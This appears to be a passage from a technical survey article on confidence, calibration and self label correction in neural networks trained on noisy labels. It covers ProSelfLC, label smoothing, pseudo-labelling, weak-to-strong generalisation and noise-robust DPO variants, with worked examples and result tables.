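| Method | Accuracy (%) | Confidence (%) | Confidence minus accuracy (points) |
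|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 47.6 | 48.7 | +1.1 |
| Best label smoothing | 57.6 | 13.1 | −44.5 |
| ProSelfLC without sharpening | 65.7 | 9.6 | −56.1 |
| ProSelfLC with sharpening | 68.4 | 79.7 | +11.3 |

Without sharpening, ProSelfLC was less confident than the smoothed network but 8.1 points more accurate. Sharpening raised its confidence eightfold and added 2.7 points, so three quarters of the method's lead over smoothing came without high confidence. The most confident network in the table is also the most accurate, which supports the cautious conclusion that a confident learner need not generalise worse. The results give less support to the claim that the method works because it rewards confidence.

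However, the share depends on the baseline. Cross-entropy reached 63.0% in the 18-layer runs before it began to memorise, so ideal early stopping would have beaten the best smoothing by more than five points. Measured from 63.0%, ProSelfLC's gain splits evenly, with 2.7 points without sharpening and another 2.7 with it. This baseline is a little generous to cross-entropy because it takes the best moment on the test curve. Either way, much of ProSelfLC's gain over ordinary training comes from avoiding late memorisation.

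These figures also weaken the second step of the 2021 argument. In the runs with asymmetric noise, ProSelfLC had the lowest entropy even without sharpening. But in the 2022 runs, the version without sharpening had the lowest confidence. The type of noise probably explains most of the difference. The 40% asymmetric noise left 60 of the 100 classes with entirely correct labels, so a network could become confident about most images, whereas the 40% symmetric noise put wrong labels in every class. When the software treats the target as a constant, correction at temperature 1 does not push confidence up, so the network's confidence depends on the labels.

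ProSelfLC gives a network's predictions less weight when they are less confident, which makes the unsharpened result puzzling. If a prediction gives its top class 9.6% and spreads the rest evenly over the other 99 classes, epsilon stays below 0.03 even at the end of training, and the target is almost identical to the given label. So unless the network was much more confident on its training images than the 9.6% figure suggests, label correction can have had little effect, and something else, perhaps the training settings, would have to account for much of the 8.1 points.

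The 2.7 points from sharpening don't measure the effect of confidence alone either, because sharpening also lets the method overrule more labels, and some of the points may come from that. Isolating confidence would require keeping the set of corrected labels the same and varying only how sharp their targets are.

Dividing all the logits of the unsharpened network by a small enough temperature after training would raise its confidence from 9.6% to 80% or more without changing its 65.7% accuracy. A trained network's confidence therefore cannot by itself make it generalise better or worse. Encouraging or discouraging confidence can affect generalisation only during training, by changing what the network learns.

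### Accuracy and calibration come apart

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, provide evidence from clean labels that is independent of ProSelfLC. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 and tracked its test loss and test error. Both fell when the learning rate dropped at epoch 250. The test loss then rose, while the error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by becoming more certain. In this experiment, the network became more accurate while becoming overconfident.

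With noisy labels, the same late phase of training can instead lower test accuracy, as it did for the MNIST network of Baygorrea and Gomes. So growing confidence is a sign that a network is fitting its training labels more closely, and whether this helps depends on the labels.

A network that gains accuracy this way may still report probabilities that nobody should take literally. Guo and colleagues call a classifier calibrated if, among predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 in 100 are correct, and likewise for every other level. They compute the expected calibration error (ECE), which Müller and colleagues also used, by sorting n predictions into bins B_m by confidence and comparing the accuracy and mean confidence of each bin:

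$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

An old five-layer network was well calibrated on CIFAR-100, whereas a 110-layer residual network was more accurate but much too confident. Calibration got worse with more depth, more width and less weight decay. It kept improving as weight decay increased beyond the amount that gave the best accuracy.

Model size cannot fully explain overconfidence. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) cites a wide residual network from Guo's work that had a mean confidence of 87% but an accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-100. It then shows that logistic regression, a far simpler model, is also overconfident at every level of confidence, and that its calibration error grows in proportion to the ratio of input features to training examples.

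In an appendix to the 2021 ProSelfLC paper, Wang and colleagues report an expected calibration error (ECE) on the CIFAR-100 test set of 41.0% for cross-entropy and 15.7% for ProSelfLC. When they sharpened the outputs of both networks, the errors fell to 18.3% and 4.2% at a temperature of 1/4, and to 9.9% and 2.4% at 1/8. Sharpening makes predictions more confident, and it reduced the error, so the networks must have been underconfident.

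The size of the first figure also suggests underconfidence. Cross-entropy was right on 59.5% of test images with 40% asymmetric noise, so even 100% confidence on every image would have made it overconfident by only 40.5 points. If underconfidence accounts for nearly all of the error, mean confidence was about 18% for cross-entropy and 52% for ProSelfLC. The network with the lowest entropy was still less confident than its accuracy warranted. This experiment therefore shows that a network can benefit from being less underconfident, but it provides little evidence about overconfidence.

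The sharpened version from 2022 is overconfident. On CIFAR-100 its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 11 points. In the noisy protein test, the mean probability of its top class was 99.2% and its accuracy was 92.2%, so its ECE must have been at least 7.0%. Someone who read the outputs as probabilities would expect about one error in 125 predictions and would get nearly ten. Its mean confidence in its wrong predictions must have been at least 89.7%, the value it would have if the whole average shortfall from certainty, 0.8 points, came from the 7.8% of predictions that were wrong.

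In the table above, cross-entropy has the smallest average gap between confidence and accuracy, but also the lowest accuracy. (Overconfidence and underconfidence partly cancel in that average.) Smoothing and unsharpened ProSelfLC have much larger gaps but higher accuracy. So a network's average calibration does not determine its accuracy.

### Repairing confidence after training

If calibration is a separate problem, it can be fixed separately. Guo and colleagues recommend temperature scaling, which rescales a trained network's logits by a single temperature chosen on held-out data. On most of their datasets, it worked as well as or better than more complex methods.

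In *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021) compared networks trained normally with networks trained under regularisers that discourage confidence. The regularised networks were better calibrated straight after training, but repairs such as temperature scaling then improved their calibration less. Wang, Feng and Zhang conclude that overconfidence need not hurt the final calibration if it can be repaired afterwards, and that penalising confidence during training limits how much the repair can help.

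*h-calibration* (2025) also points out that training methods that penalise confident outputs or encourage high entropy lack a direct theoretical connection to measures of miscalibration. They also require retraining the network, whereas calibrating it after training does not. The first objection applies equally to ProSelfLC's reward for confidence, which has no term that ties confidence to accuracy.

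Noisy labels make temperature scaling harder, because the held-out data must have clean labels. Suppose a network is right about 95% of images in a ten-class problem, and 40% of the held-out labels are wrong, with the errors spread evenly. Its predictions match those labels only about 57% of the time, so temperature scaling on them would push its confidence towards 57%, far below its true accuracy. Only a small number of clean labels is needed, since temperature scaling fits a single number, and the trusted images that the ProSelfLC experiments set aside for tuning would be more than enough.

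### Knowing which predictions to reject

Some uses of confidence depend only on how it ranks predictions. In selective classification, a system accepts its most confident predictions and passes the rest to a person, such as a doctor. Coverage is the share of predictions it accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. If a system accepts 6,000 of 10,000 images and gets 60 of those wrong, its coverage is 60% and its risk is 1%. The size of the probabilities doesn't matter, as long as wrong predictions tend to rank below right ones.

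A classifier can be good at deciding which predictions to reject and still be badly calibrated, or the reverse. Raising every confidence score to the thousandth power would ruin calibration without changing how the predictions rank. A network with 72% confidence in every prediction and 72% accuracy would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help decide which predictions to reject.

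Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, tested how smoothing affects the ranking of predictions by confidence. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on ImageNet, and a third network that labels each pixel of street scenes. For each network, they varied only the smoothing weight between runs. They left out data augmentation that blends labels because it would have interfered with the test. Smoothing slightly reduced the error rate when the system accepted nearly every prediction, but increased it when the system accepted fewer, and stronger smoothing did more damage. When at most 1% of accepted predictions on ImageNet could be wrong, the smoothed networks could accept almost none. In one street scene, a smoothed network and an ordinary one both mistook part of a pavement for road, but only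 the ordinary network was unsure about it.

At first sight this is odd, because smoothing treats every label alike. A network that fitted its smoothed targets exactly would give less confident predictions in the same order as before. Xia and colleagues trace the damage to images that the network fits less well. Let p be the probability that the network gives its top class, and c the true probability that this class is correct. Averaged over the labels that such an image could have, the slope of ordinary cross-entropy on the top logit is p − c. With smoothing it is p − (1 − ε)c − ε/K, and the difference is

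$$\varepsilon\Big(c - \frac{1}{K}\Big)$$

This is the extra downward push that smoothing gives the top logit. With 1,000 classes and an epsilon of 0.1, the push is 0.1 if the prediction is certain to be right, 0.01 if it has a one in ten chance of being right, and practically zero if it is certain to be wrong. Smoothing therefore lowers confidence most for the predictions most likely to be right, so mistakes move up the confidence ranking.

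A single temperature is the wrong fix here. With two classes, it doesn't change how predictions rank by confidence, so it cannot help. Xia and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance with logit normalisation, which rescales each image's logits by their overall size after training. This makes the network less certain where the top logit is large, which offsets the uneven effect of smoothing.

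The result matters beyond one experiment because smoothing is so common in ImageNet training that papers often don't mention it. Earlier surveys of downloadable models had found strong classifiers whose confidence scores were surprisingly bad at separating errors from correct predictions. Xia and colleagues found that many of these models had used smoothing and suggest it as one cause. Other methods can cause the problem too. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports that most calibration methods are useless or harmful for detecting misclassified examples. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends this finding to most confidence estimation methods.

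This counts against penalising confidence by default, since smoothing can slightly improve accuracy but make the ranking of predictions by confidence worse. It doesn't show that ProSelfLC ranks its errors well. In the protein test, its average confidence was 99.2% and its accuracy was 92.2%. In the most favourable case, where all the doubt fell on wrong predictions, a confidence threshold could separate right from wrong quite well, even though the model would be about 90% confident in its mistakes. If the doubt fell mostly on correct predictions, the ranking would be useless. Both cases are compatible with these averages.

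Label noise probably damages the ranking too, though Xia and colleagues used the datasets' original labels and didn't test the effect of adding noise. Until a network starts to memorise the wrong labels, symmetric noise affects its predictions much as label smoothing does. With 1,000 classes, 40% symmetric noise is equivalent to an epsilon of about 0.4, and adding smoothing of 0.1 raises the total to 0.46. By the formula above, this pushes the top logit down more than four times as hard as smoothing of 0.1 does on clean labels. Correcting the labels should reduce this push if the corrections are right, so it could improve the ranking as well as the accuracy. The 2021 ProSelfLC paper reports accuracy, entropy and calibration error but not risk at a given coverage, so it doesn't test this.

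## What happens when a model is confident in the wrong targets?

A network that corrects its own labels can also corrupt them. If it takes a cat for a fox, self label correction moves the target towards "fox". Training on that target can make the next prediction more confident, which moves the next target further. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, describe this as confirmation bias: the network overfits to wrong labels that it predicted itself. (The same team had estimated trust from the loss on each image.)

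### One photograph over several rounds

Suppose an annotator correctly labels a photograph of a cat, but the network gives "fox" a probability of 0.65 and "cat" 0.35. In this example, the method holds epsilon at 0.9 and sharpens the prediction with a temperature of 0.5, and the network fits each target fully before the method computes the next one. In the last two columns, a positive number means that training raises the fox logit.

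| Round | "Fox" in the prediction | "Fox" after sharpening | "Fox" in the target | Pull from the target | Pull from the label alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.70 | +0.05 | −0.65 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.76 | +0.06 | −0.70 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.82 | +0.06 | −0.76 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.86 | +0.04 | −0.82 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.88 | +0.02 | −0.86 |
| Settled | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0 | −0.89 |

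The prediction ends up equal to the target, so the gradient is zero even though the network assigns 89% probability to the wrong class. With ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient back towards "cat" would have grown as the mistake got worse. The mistake doesn't show up in the training loss either, which falls from 0.62 to 0.36 nats over these rounds while the loss on the true label rises from 1.05 to 2.16.

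The tipping point is a starting probability of about 0.57 for "fox". Below that, the network's prediction returns to the label, "cat". At an epsilon of 0.8, it always returns to "cat". With a hundred classes, ProSelfLC has a similar tipping point at the end of training. A wrong prediction with a probability above about 0.64 climbs to about 0.90 and stays there. With three classes, ProSelfLC's epsilon is too low for the wrong prediction to persist.

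The loop also requires a step that makes the target more confident than the prediction, such as sharpening or using a hard label. A soft target at temperature 1, treated as a constant, cannot move a prediction away from the given label.

### Pseudo-labels with few real labels

Arazo and colleagues studied the extreme case, in which the target for some images is entirely the network's own prediction. They kept the correct labels of 500 or 4,000 CIFAR-10 images and hid the rest. After each epoch, the network's soft predictions on the unlabelled images became the targets for those images in the next epoch. The table gives validation error in percent.

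| Training method | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labels | 52.4 | 11.4 | 48.5 |
| At least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.1 | 10.9 | 46.6 |
| Mixup | 32.1 | 7.2 | 41.8 |
| Both | 13.7 | 6.9 | 38.8 |

Mixup blends pairs of images and their targets, so it softens the targets much as label smoothing does. The other remedy puts more labelled images in each batch. Without it, when 500 images are labelled, an average batch of 100 contains only one of them, so the network's own guesses dominate nearly every update. Together, the two remedies removed about three quarters of the error. However, increasing the number of labelled images per batch from 16 to 64 raised the error with 500 labels to 19.4%.

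Plain pseudo-labelling may have been worse than ignoring the unlabelled images. A network trained on the 500 labelled images alone had a test error of 43.6%, although that run also used dropout and stronger image alterations. Arazo and colleagues found that the network's certainty on the images it got wrong rose sharply during plain pseudo-labelling. Mixup and the extra labelled images both kept it lower.

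Their loss also contained a term that rewards low-entropy predictions and another that encourages the average prediction to spread evenly over the classes. They varied the weights of both, using 500 labels, mixup and 16 labelled images per batch:

| Class-balance weight | Entropy weight 0.1 | Entropy weight 0.4 | Entropy weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22.9 | 29.6 | 84.0 |
| 0.8 | 23.5 | 13.7 | 25.9 |
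| 2 | 31.3 | 14.8 | 23.4 |

Rewarding confidence strongly, with little to keep the classes balanced, led to an error of 84%, close to the 90% that random guessing would give. But rewarding confidence too weakly also increased the error. With a class-balance weight of 0.8, raising the entropy weight from 0.1 to 0.4 cut the error by almost ten percentage points. With 4,000 labels, the combination that had given 84% was still the worst, at 34.0%, and most of the others were between 7% and 9%.

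The results with 500 labels were also sensitive to the choice of network and dropout rate. The recipe that gave 13.7% error on a 13-layer network gave 29.5% on a wide residual network. Adding dropout to the wide network at a rate of 0.1 lowered the error to 14.1%, but a rate of 0.3 raised it to 30.6%.

*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) found that, on partly labelled data, confirmation bias gets worse as labels get scarcer, and that extra pseudo-labels help more when added early in training. *Design Choices for Enhancing Noisy Student Self-Training* (Radhakrishnan, Davis and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem when a separate teacher supplies the labels. The student overfits the teacher's mistakes, so the labels stop improving from one round to the next.

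### A failed run in ProSelfLC's own results

The sudden drop that Wang and colleagues saw on CIFAR-100 with 60% symmetric noise looks like this kind of failure. Raising B, the steepness of the trust schedule, from 14 to 16 cut ProSelfLC's accuracy from 47.4% to 32.3%, below the 37.9% of plain cross-entropy.

At every point in training, the global part of the trust differs between the two schedules by at most 0.03. Accuracy had barely moved as B went from 8 to 14, so a gradual effect of steepness can't easily explain a fall of 15 points. A tipping point could explain it, since a small difference in trust would then decide which predictions lock in. An unlucky run could also explain it, as each setting was run with only one random seed. At 40% symmetric noise, a B of 14 and a B of 16 both gave 59.0%.

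The network did not collapse to a few classes. The test set has the same number of examples from each of its hundred classes, so a network that scores 32.3% must predict at least 33 of them.

Giving the model's predictions little weight early in training guards against confident mistakes, but it also leaves the targets mostly set by the noisy labels while the network may be memorising them. A steeper schedule weights the labels slightly more early on and then shifts weight to the predictions faster. If the network has memorised many label errors by then, the shift preserves them. Anyone who tunes B on trusted images, as Wang and colleagues did, has a chance to notice this failure, which would otherwise go undetected.

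### Where early predictions are least reliable

Label correction works best when the network's mistakes are largely unrelated to the annotator's. Instance-dependent noise violates this condition. If an annotator labelled a blurred photograph of a cat "dog", the photograph is likely to be hard for the network too, so the network's predictions are least reliable on the examples whose labels most need correcting.

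Asymmetric noise causes trouble earlier in training. *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) sorts images into probably clean and probably mislabelled by fitting two bell curves to their losses. On CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise, ten epochs of ordinary training were enough for the network to overfit the errors, and most losses were so close to zero that the two groups were hard to tell apart. Adding the confidence penalty during those first epochs spread the losses out. Later, once the method has reliable targets, it encourages confidence by sharpening them.

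Rare classes are vulnerable even at low noise rates. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 cats and 50 lynxes, and annotators label 5% of the cats "lynx". Half of the photographs labelled "lynx" then show cats. A network that learns the average of those photographs at first represents lynxes poorly, so its predictions are a poor basis for correcting the labels.

Liu's advice to prefer smoothing over loss correction for rare images is based on a two-class theorem. The theorem assumes that the network memorises its targets, meaning that it outputs each class with the probability the target gives it. Loss correction strengthens the majority label, so smoothing gives lower error only when most of an image's noisy labels are wrong.

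In the simplest case, a cat image appears once, labelled "fox", and 20% of labels are wrong. Loss correction gives "fox" a weight of 1.33, which Liu caps at 1. Smoothing with an epsilon of 0.1 gives "fox" 0.95 and "cat" 0.05. Smoothing therefore limits the damage when the label is wrong, but averaged over right and wrong labels, the error by Liu's measure is 0.20 with loss correction and 0.23 with smoothing. Smoothing has the lower average error only if the noise rate for that image is above 50%. Liu mentions such excessive noise too, and suggests that rare images may have higher noise rates because people find them harder to recognise.

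Liu also gives a lower bound on the probability that loss correction backfires, but the bound is too high for small odd numbers of labels. With three labels and 20% noise, it gives 21%, while counting the possible outcomes gives about 10%.

The theorem does not cover self label correction, which uses predictions instead of noise rates. Still, a network's prediction for a rare image depends heavily on the one or two labels the network has seen for it, so sharpening that prediction carries a similar risk. Liu also proves that under peer loss, which rewards confidence, complete certainty in the wrong class for a rare image can give a lower training loss than certainty in the right one. Liu worries that the rare images in a real dataset may show people from groups that the data already underrepresents.

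### Checking the corrections

The simplest safeguard is a confidence threshold, which uses a prediction as a target only if its top probability exceeds, say, 0.95. This would have stopped the cat photograph above from becoming a "fox", but it would let through any mistake made with confidence above the threshold. It also rejects many correct predictions. With ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, an averaging network is about 60% confident in its correct answers, so the threshold rejects all of them. *RegMixMatch*, a 2025 method for partly labelled data, aims to use the low-confidence images that thresholds discard. It also reports that mixup, the remedy that helped Arazo and colleagues most, can make the artificial labels less pure.

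*Is your noise correction noisy?* (Albert, Arazo and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that checks the corrected labels as well as the original ones. The method first uses the loss to find images whose labels look wrong. For each of these images, it guesses a new label by averaging the predictions on two slightly altered copies and sharpening the result. It then computes the pseudo-loss, which is the cross-entropy between this guess and the prediction on the original image, and gives guesses with a high pseudo-loss little weight in training.

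The table shows the effect on test accuracy, in percent. In the middle column, 20% of the CIFAR-100 images have wrong labels and another 40% are replaced with images from outside the hundred classes, so no label is right for them. The last column uses small ImageNet pictures, with 40% of the labels corrupted by images from the web.

| Method | CIFAR-100, 40% wrong labels | CIFAR-100, mixed noise | Web noise |
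|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66.3 | 59.5 | 46.4 |
| Correction | 74.5 | 69.2 | 55.1 |
| Correction, weighted by pseudo-loss | 75.6 | 69.5 | 55.7 |

Correcting the labels gained eight to ten points, and checking the corrections added at most one more. Checking added one to two points when Albert and colleagues also trained the network to give similar features to images of the same class, because a wrong correction then distorts the features of other images too.

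The pseudo-loss depends partly on the network's confidence. Suppose the network gives "fox" 0.95 and "cat" 0.05 for every copy of a cat photograph. The pseudo-loss is then 0.06, compared with 0.92 for a hesitant split of 0.6 and 0.4, so the confident mistake is accepted as correct. Albert and colleagues found the pseudo-loss about as good as confidence or entropy at picking out correct guesses. Its practical advantage is that it needs no hand-set threshold, because the method fits two groups to the pseudo-losses during training. They also found that wrong guesses became harder to detect late in training, as the network grew more certain of them. Every measure they tried was much worse at finding wrong labels in web data than in artificially corrupted data.

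DivideMix looks for independence in a second network. Each network sorts the images for the other, so a mislabelled photograph that one has memorised may still have a high loss in the other. For images judged clean, the target mixes the given label with the network's prediction. For the rest, the method discards the label and uses the average prediction of both networks. Li and colleagues measured how much the second network adds to final accuracy:

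| Method | CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | CIFAR-100, 80% symmetric |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 72.3 | 8.8 |
| One network that sorts its own images | 90.6 | 56.3 |
| Two networks, tested singly | 91.4 | 57.6 |
| Two networks, predictions averaged | 92.1 | 59.6 |

Having the networks check each other raised accuracy by about one point, and averaging their predictions at test time added another one or two. Most of the improvement over cross-entropy came from parts of the method that a single network can use. Li and colleagues report that training took 5.2 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 4.3 for a simpler two-network method. The bigger limitation is that both networks learn from the same labels. If annotators consistently call one kind of cat a fox, both networks will probably learn the mistake, and neither can correct the other.

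### Class balance and collapse

DivideMix and Arazo et al. both use a class-balance term to guard against the network giving every image the same label. The term penalises the gap between the average prediction and an assumed mix of classes, usually a uniform one. With ten classes and a uniform mix, the penalty is 1.85 if the average prediction puts 0.91 on one class and 0.01 on each of the others, and 0 if it is balanced. Mistaking ten cats for foxes and ten foxes for cats adds no penalty, because the average prediction stays the same. If the real classes are unequal in size, assuming a uniform mix pushes the network to predict rare classes too often.

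Recent work on test-time adaptation explains how such a collapse starts. In this setting, a trained network adjusts to new images without labels, often by minimising the entropy of its predictions. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, argue that this method amplifies whatever skew the predictions already have. They trained a tumour classifier on tissue images from one hospital and adapted it to images from others, where about half were normal. Entropy minimisation lowered the share of images classified as normal from 62.8% to 52.4% at one hospital, but raised it from 85.0% to 100% at another.

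Entropy minimisation also reinforced the errors of a thousand-class network on foggy photographs. The share it classified as geysers rose from 25.5% to 99.3%, when the true share was 0.2%. According to Nielen and colleagues, fog had pushed the features of many classes into the geyser region. Minimising entropy drew that merged group closer together instead of separating the classes.

This is a harsher setting than label noise, because no given labels counteract the model's errors. *Lost in Retraining* (2025) studies simple statistical models that repeatedly fit data they generated themselves. In its simulations, the models collapsed, but adding a single outside data point prevented this. The result suggests that even a little outside information can matter a lot, although these models are not classifiers and avoiding collapse is much easier than being accurate.

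As a remedy, Nielen and colleagues divide each image's entropy loss by the number of classes times the share of predictions that go to its predicted class. An image classified as a geyser would start with a weight of 0.004, while an image whose predicted class receives an equal share of predictions would have a weight of 1. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, a residual network reached 31.4% accuracy without adaptation, 32.2% with plain entropy minimisation and 48.8% with the reweighting. The method estimates the class shares from recent predictions, so it is less reliable when images of one class arrive together. When they did, a vision transformer reached 53.0% with plain entropy minimisation. With reweighting, it reached 56.2% if the estimate changed slowly but 42.2% if it changed quickly.

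## Do the same trade-offs appear when language models learn from imperfect labels?

Most of the image classifiers in earlier sections started from random weights, so anything they had learned that contradicted a wrong label came from other, equally noisy labels. A large language model, however, first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text, and developers then fine-tune it (train it further) on a particular task. When a fine-tuning label is wrong, the model may already predict the right answer, in which case relying on that prediction should be safer.

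### Weak models that label for strong ones

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and used its probabilities, errors included, as training targets for a larger model. Their measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the larger model (the student) recovers:

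$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

The ceiling is the larger model's accuracy after fine-tuning on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a student that scores 75% has recovered half the gap.

Burns and colleagues also tried an auxiliary confidence loss, which mixes the student's own prediction into the target:

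$$t = (1-\varepsilon)\,w + \varepsilon\,\hat{p}$$

Here w is the weak model's probability vector and p̂ is the student's prediction hardened into a one-hot vector. This is the hard bootstrapping of Reed and colleagues, with a weak model in place of the annotator. Over the first fifth of training, epsilon rises from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others. No gradient can flow through a hardened prediction, so treating the target as a constant makes no difference.

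Suppose the student gives a true statement a 0.8 probability of being true, and the weak model gives it 0.3. Training on the weak label alone pushes the student's logit for "true" down with a gradient of 0.5. With an epsilon of 0.75 and the student's prediction hardened to 1, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student becomes slightly more confident and can keep disagreeing with the weak model. The loss hardens predictions so that half of each batch counts as "true". Like the class-balance terms in label correction, this assumes that the classes are equally common.

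On 22 language tasks, each converted to a choice between two answers, the loss raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest supervisor and the strongest student. For smaller students, it was slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. It also had little effect or did harm when supervisor and student were close in size, and on tasks where larger models did worse even with correct labels. Different methods worked best in the two other settings. For chess puzzles, the best method used a chain of models of increasing size, each labelling for the next. For predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, where ordinary fine-tuning recovered only about 10% of the gap, the best method was extra training on the text of the replies without labels.

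### Did the strong model already know?

Burns and colleagues found that, on many language tasks, prompting the largest models with five correctly labelled examples worked about as well as full fine-tuning, which suggests that the models already had the relevant knowledge and that it was easy to bring out. The confidence loss reduced the student's agreement with its supervisor mainly where the supervisor was wrong. When the gap between the two models was large, stopping training at the best point, as judged by the true labels, added about 15 points to the performance gap recovered with ordinary fine-tuning but only about 5 with the confidence loss, so the loss had already prevented much of the overfitting to the weak labels.

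However, the strong model's knowledge was not enough when the weak model's errors were easy to copy. Burns and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence to every prompt that stated the weak model's answer. The average share of the performance gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2% with ordinary fine-tuning, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. When they flipped labels at random, keeping the same overall accuracy, a simple classifier built on a strong model's features was far more accurate than the labels it was trained on. As with images, errors that follow a learnable pattern do more damage than random ones.

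Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, changed the loss instead of the target. Ordinary training minimises the forward divergence KL(w‖p), where p is the student's prediction, and they minimised the reverse, KL(p‖w). For a choice between two answers, let p and w now stand for the probabilities that the student and the weak model give to "true". The slopes on the student's logit are

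$$\text{forward: } p - w \qquad \text{reverse: } p(1-p)\left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{w}{1-w}\right]$$

If the weak label w is 0.3 and the student predicts 0.5, the forward and reverse losses have nearly equal slopes, 0.20 and 0.21. If the student predicts 0.95, the slopes are 0.65 and 0.18, so the reverse loss pulls a student that confidently disagrees towards the weak label much less strongly. However, if the student can fit the example independently of the others, both losses eventually bring its prediction to the weak label.

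Yao and colleagues prove that under the reverse loss, the student's error, measured as a KL divergence from the truth, is smaller than the supervisor's by at least KL(p‖w), the amount by which the two models disagree. The proof assumes that training changes only the last layer and that some setting of this layer gives exactly the right answers, so the strong student must already have the knowledge it needs.

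Yao and colleagues trained models far smaller than GPT-4 to predict which of two chatbot replies is more helpful or less harmful. Reverse KL outperformed forward KL in all 12 pairings of GPT-2 models. Adding the confidence loss improved results only modestly, perhaps because these smaller students had less knowledge that their supervisors lacked. Yao and colleagues warn that reverse KL may amplify extreme noise because it favours the supervisor's most confident answers.

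### Noisy preferences are a two-class problem

Developers often train chatbots on preferences, which they collect by having an annotator pick the better of two replies to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on these choices without first building a separate model to score replies. It compares how much more likely each reply has become since this training began, and converts the difference into a probability p that the chosen reply is better. The loss is −ln p, which is cross-entropy with the one-hot target [1, 0], where the first entry is for the chosen reply.

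Conservative DPO (cDPO), proposed by Eric Mitchell in 2023, uses the target [1 − η, η] instead, where η is the estimated share of flipped preferences. *C2-DPO* (2025) explains that this amounts to using soft labels in two-class classification. Since the uniform distribution over two classes is [0.5, 0.5], the cDPO target is the same as label smoothing with an epsilon of 2η.

Robust DPO (rDPO), from Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, uses the target

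$$\left[\frac{1-\eta}{1-2\eta},\; \frac{-\eta}{1-2\eta}\right]$$

This is negative smoothing with an epsilon of −2η/(1 − 2η), the weight that cancels the noise on average for two classes.

The table compares the three losses when 20% of preferences are flipped. The average target is for the reply that is actually better, assuming a clean label would always favour it. The last two columns show how hard each loss pushes the model towards the recorded preference, and a negative number means it pushes the other way.

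| Loss | Epsilon | Target | Average target | Push if the model gives the label 0.9 | Push if it gives the label 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | [1, 0] | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| cDPO | 0.4 | [0.8, 0.2] | 0.68 | −0.10 | 0.70 |
| rDPO | −0.67 | [1.33, −0.33] | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.23 |

The trade-off is the same as for images. If the model assigns the better reply a probability of 0.9 in every pair, then on average DPO lowers that probability with strength 0.10, cDPO lowers it with strength 0.22, and rDPO raises it with strength 0.10. If the model can fit a single flipped pair separately from the others, rDPO pushes hardest towards the error (last column). Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on most labels being correct.

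### What happened in tests

Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews with 40% of preferences flipped rather than 20%, using an automatic sentiment score as the true reward. At that rate cDPO's target is [0.6, 0.4], which averages to 0.52 for the better review and leaves cDPO almost no signal to learn from. The rDPO target is [3, −2], which corresponds to an epsilon of −4. They also applied each target to the older method, in which a separate reward model learns the preferences and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to score well on it. The table shows the mean reward, where 1 is close to the best possible.

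| Preference labels and target | Direct training | Separate reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, one-hot | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flipped, one-hot | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% flipped, smoothed | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flipped, negative weight | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Smoothing hurt direct training but helped the reward model, so its effect depended on the training method even within one experiment. The negative weight did best with both methods. The conditions suited it, because the flips were random, the flip rate was known, and the researchers had dropped every pair in which neither review was clearly better.

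They then used real preference data from Anthropic with an unknown noise rate, and measured how often a language model acting as judge preferred the trained model's replies to the ones annotators had chosen. For a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, this win rate improved on the starting model's by 45.8% with DPO, 39.2% with cDPO and 51.2% with rDPO. For GPT-2, the improvements were 22.2%, 18.3% and 24.3%. They set η to 0.1 for both rDPO and cDPO because that value worked best for rDPO, so it may have suited cDPO less well.

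rDPO's advantage does not come from the model already knowing the right answer, since its target ignores what the model believes. It comes from having many similar pairs, most of them labelled correctly. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the method needs roughly 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many examples as DPO needs with clean data, which is 2.8 times at 20% noise and 25 times at 40%. Their theory also assumes bounded model outputs, which rules out the bottomless loss that negative smoothing can otherwise have.

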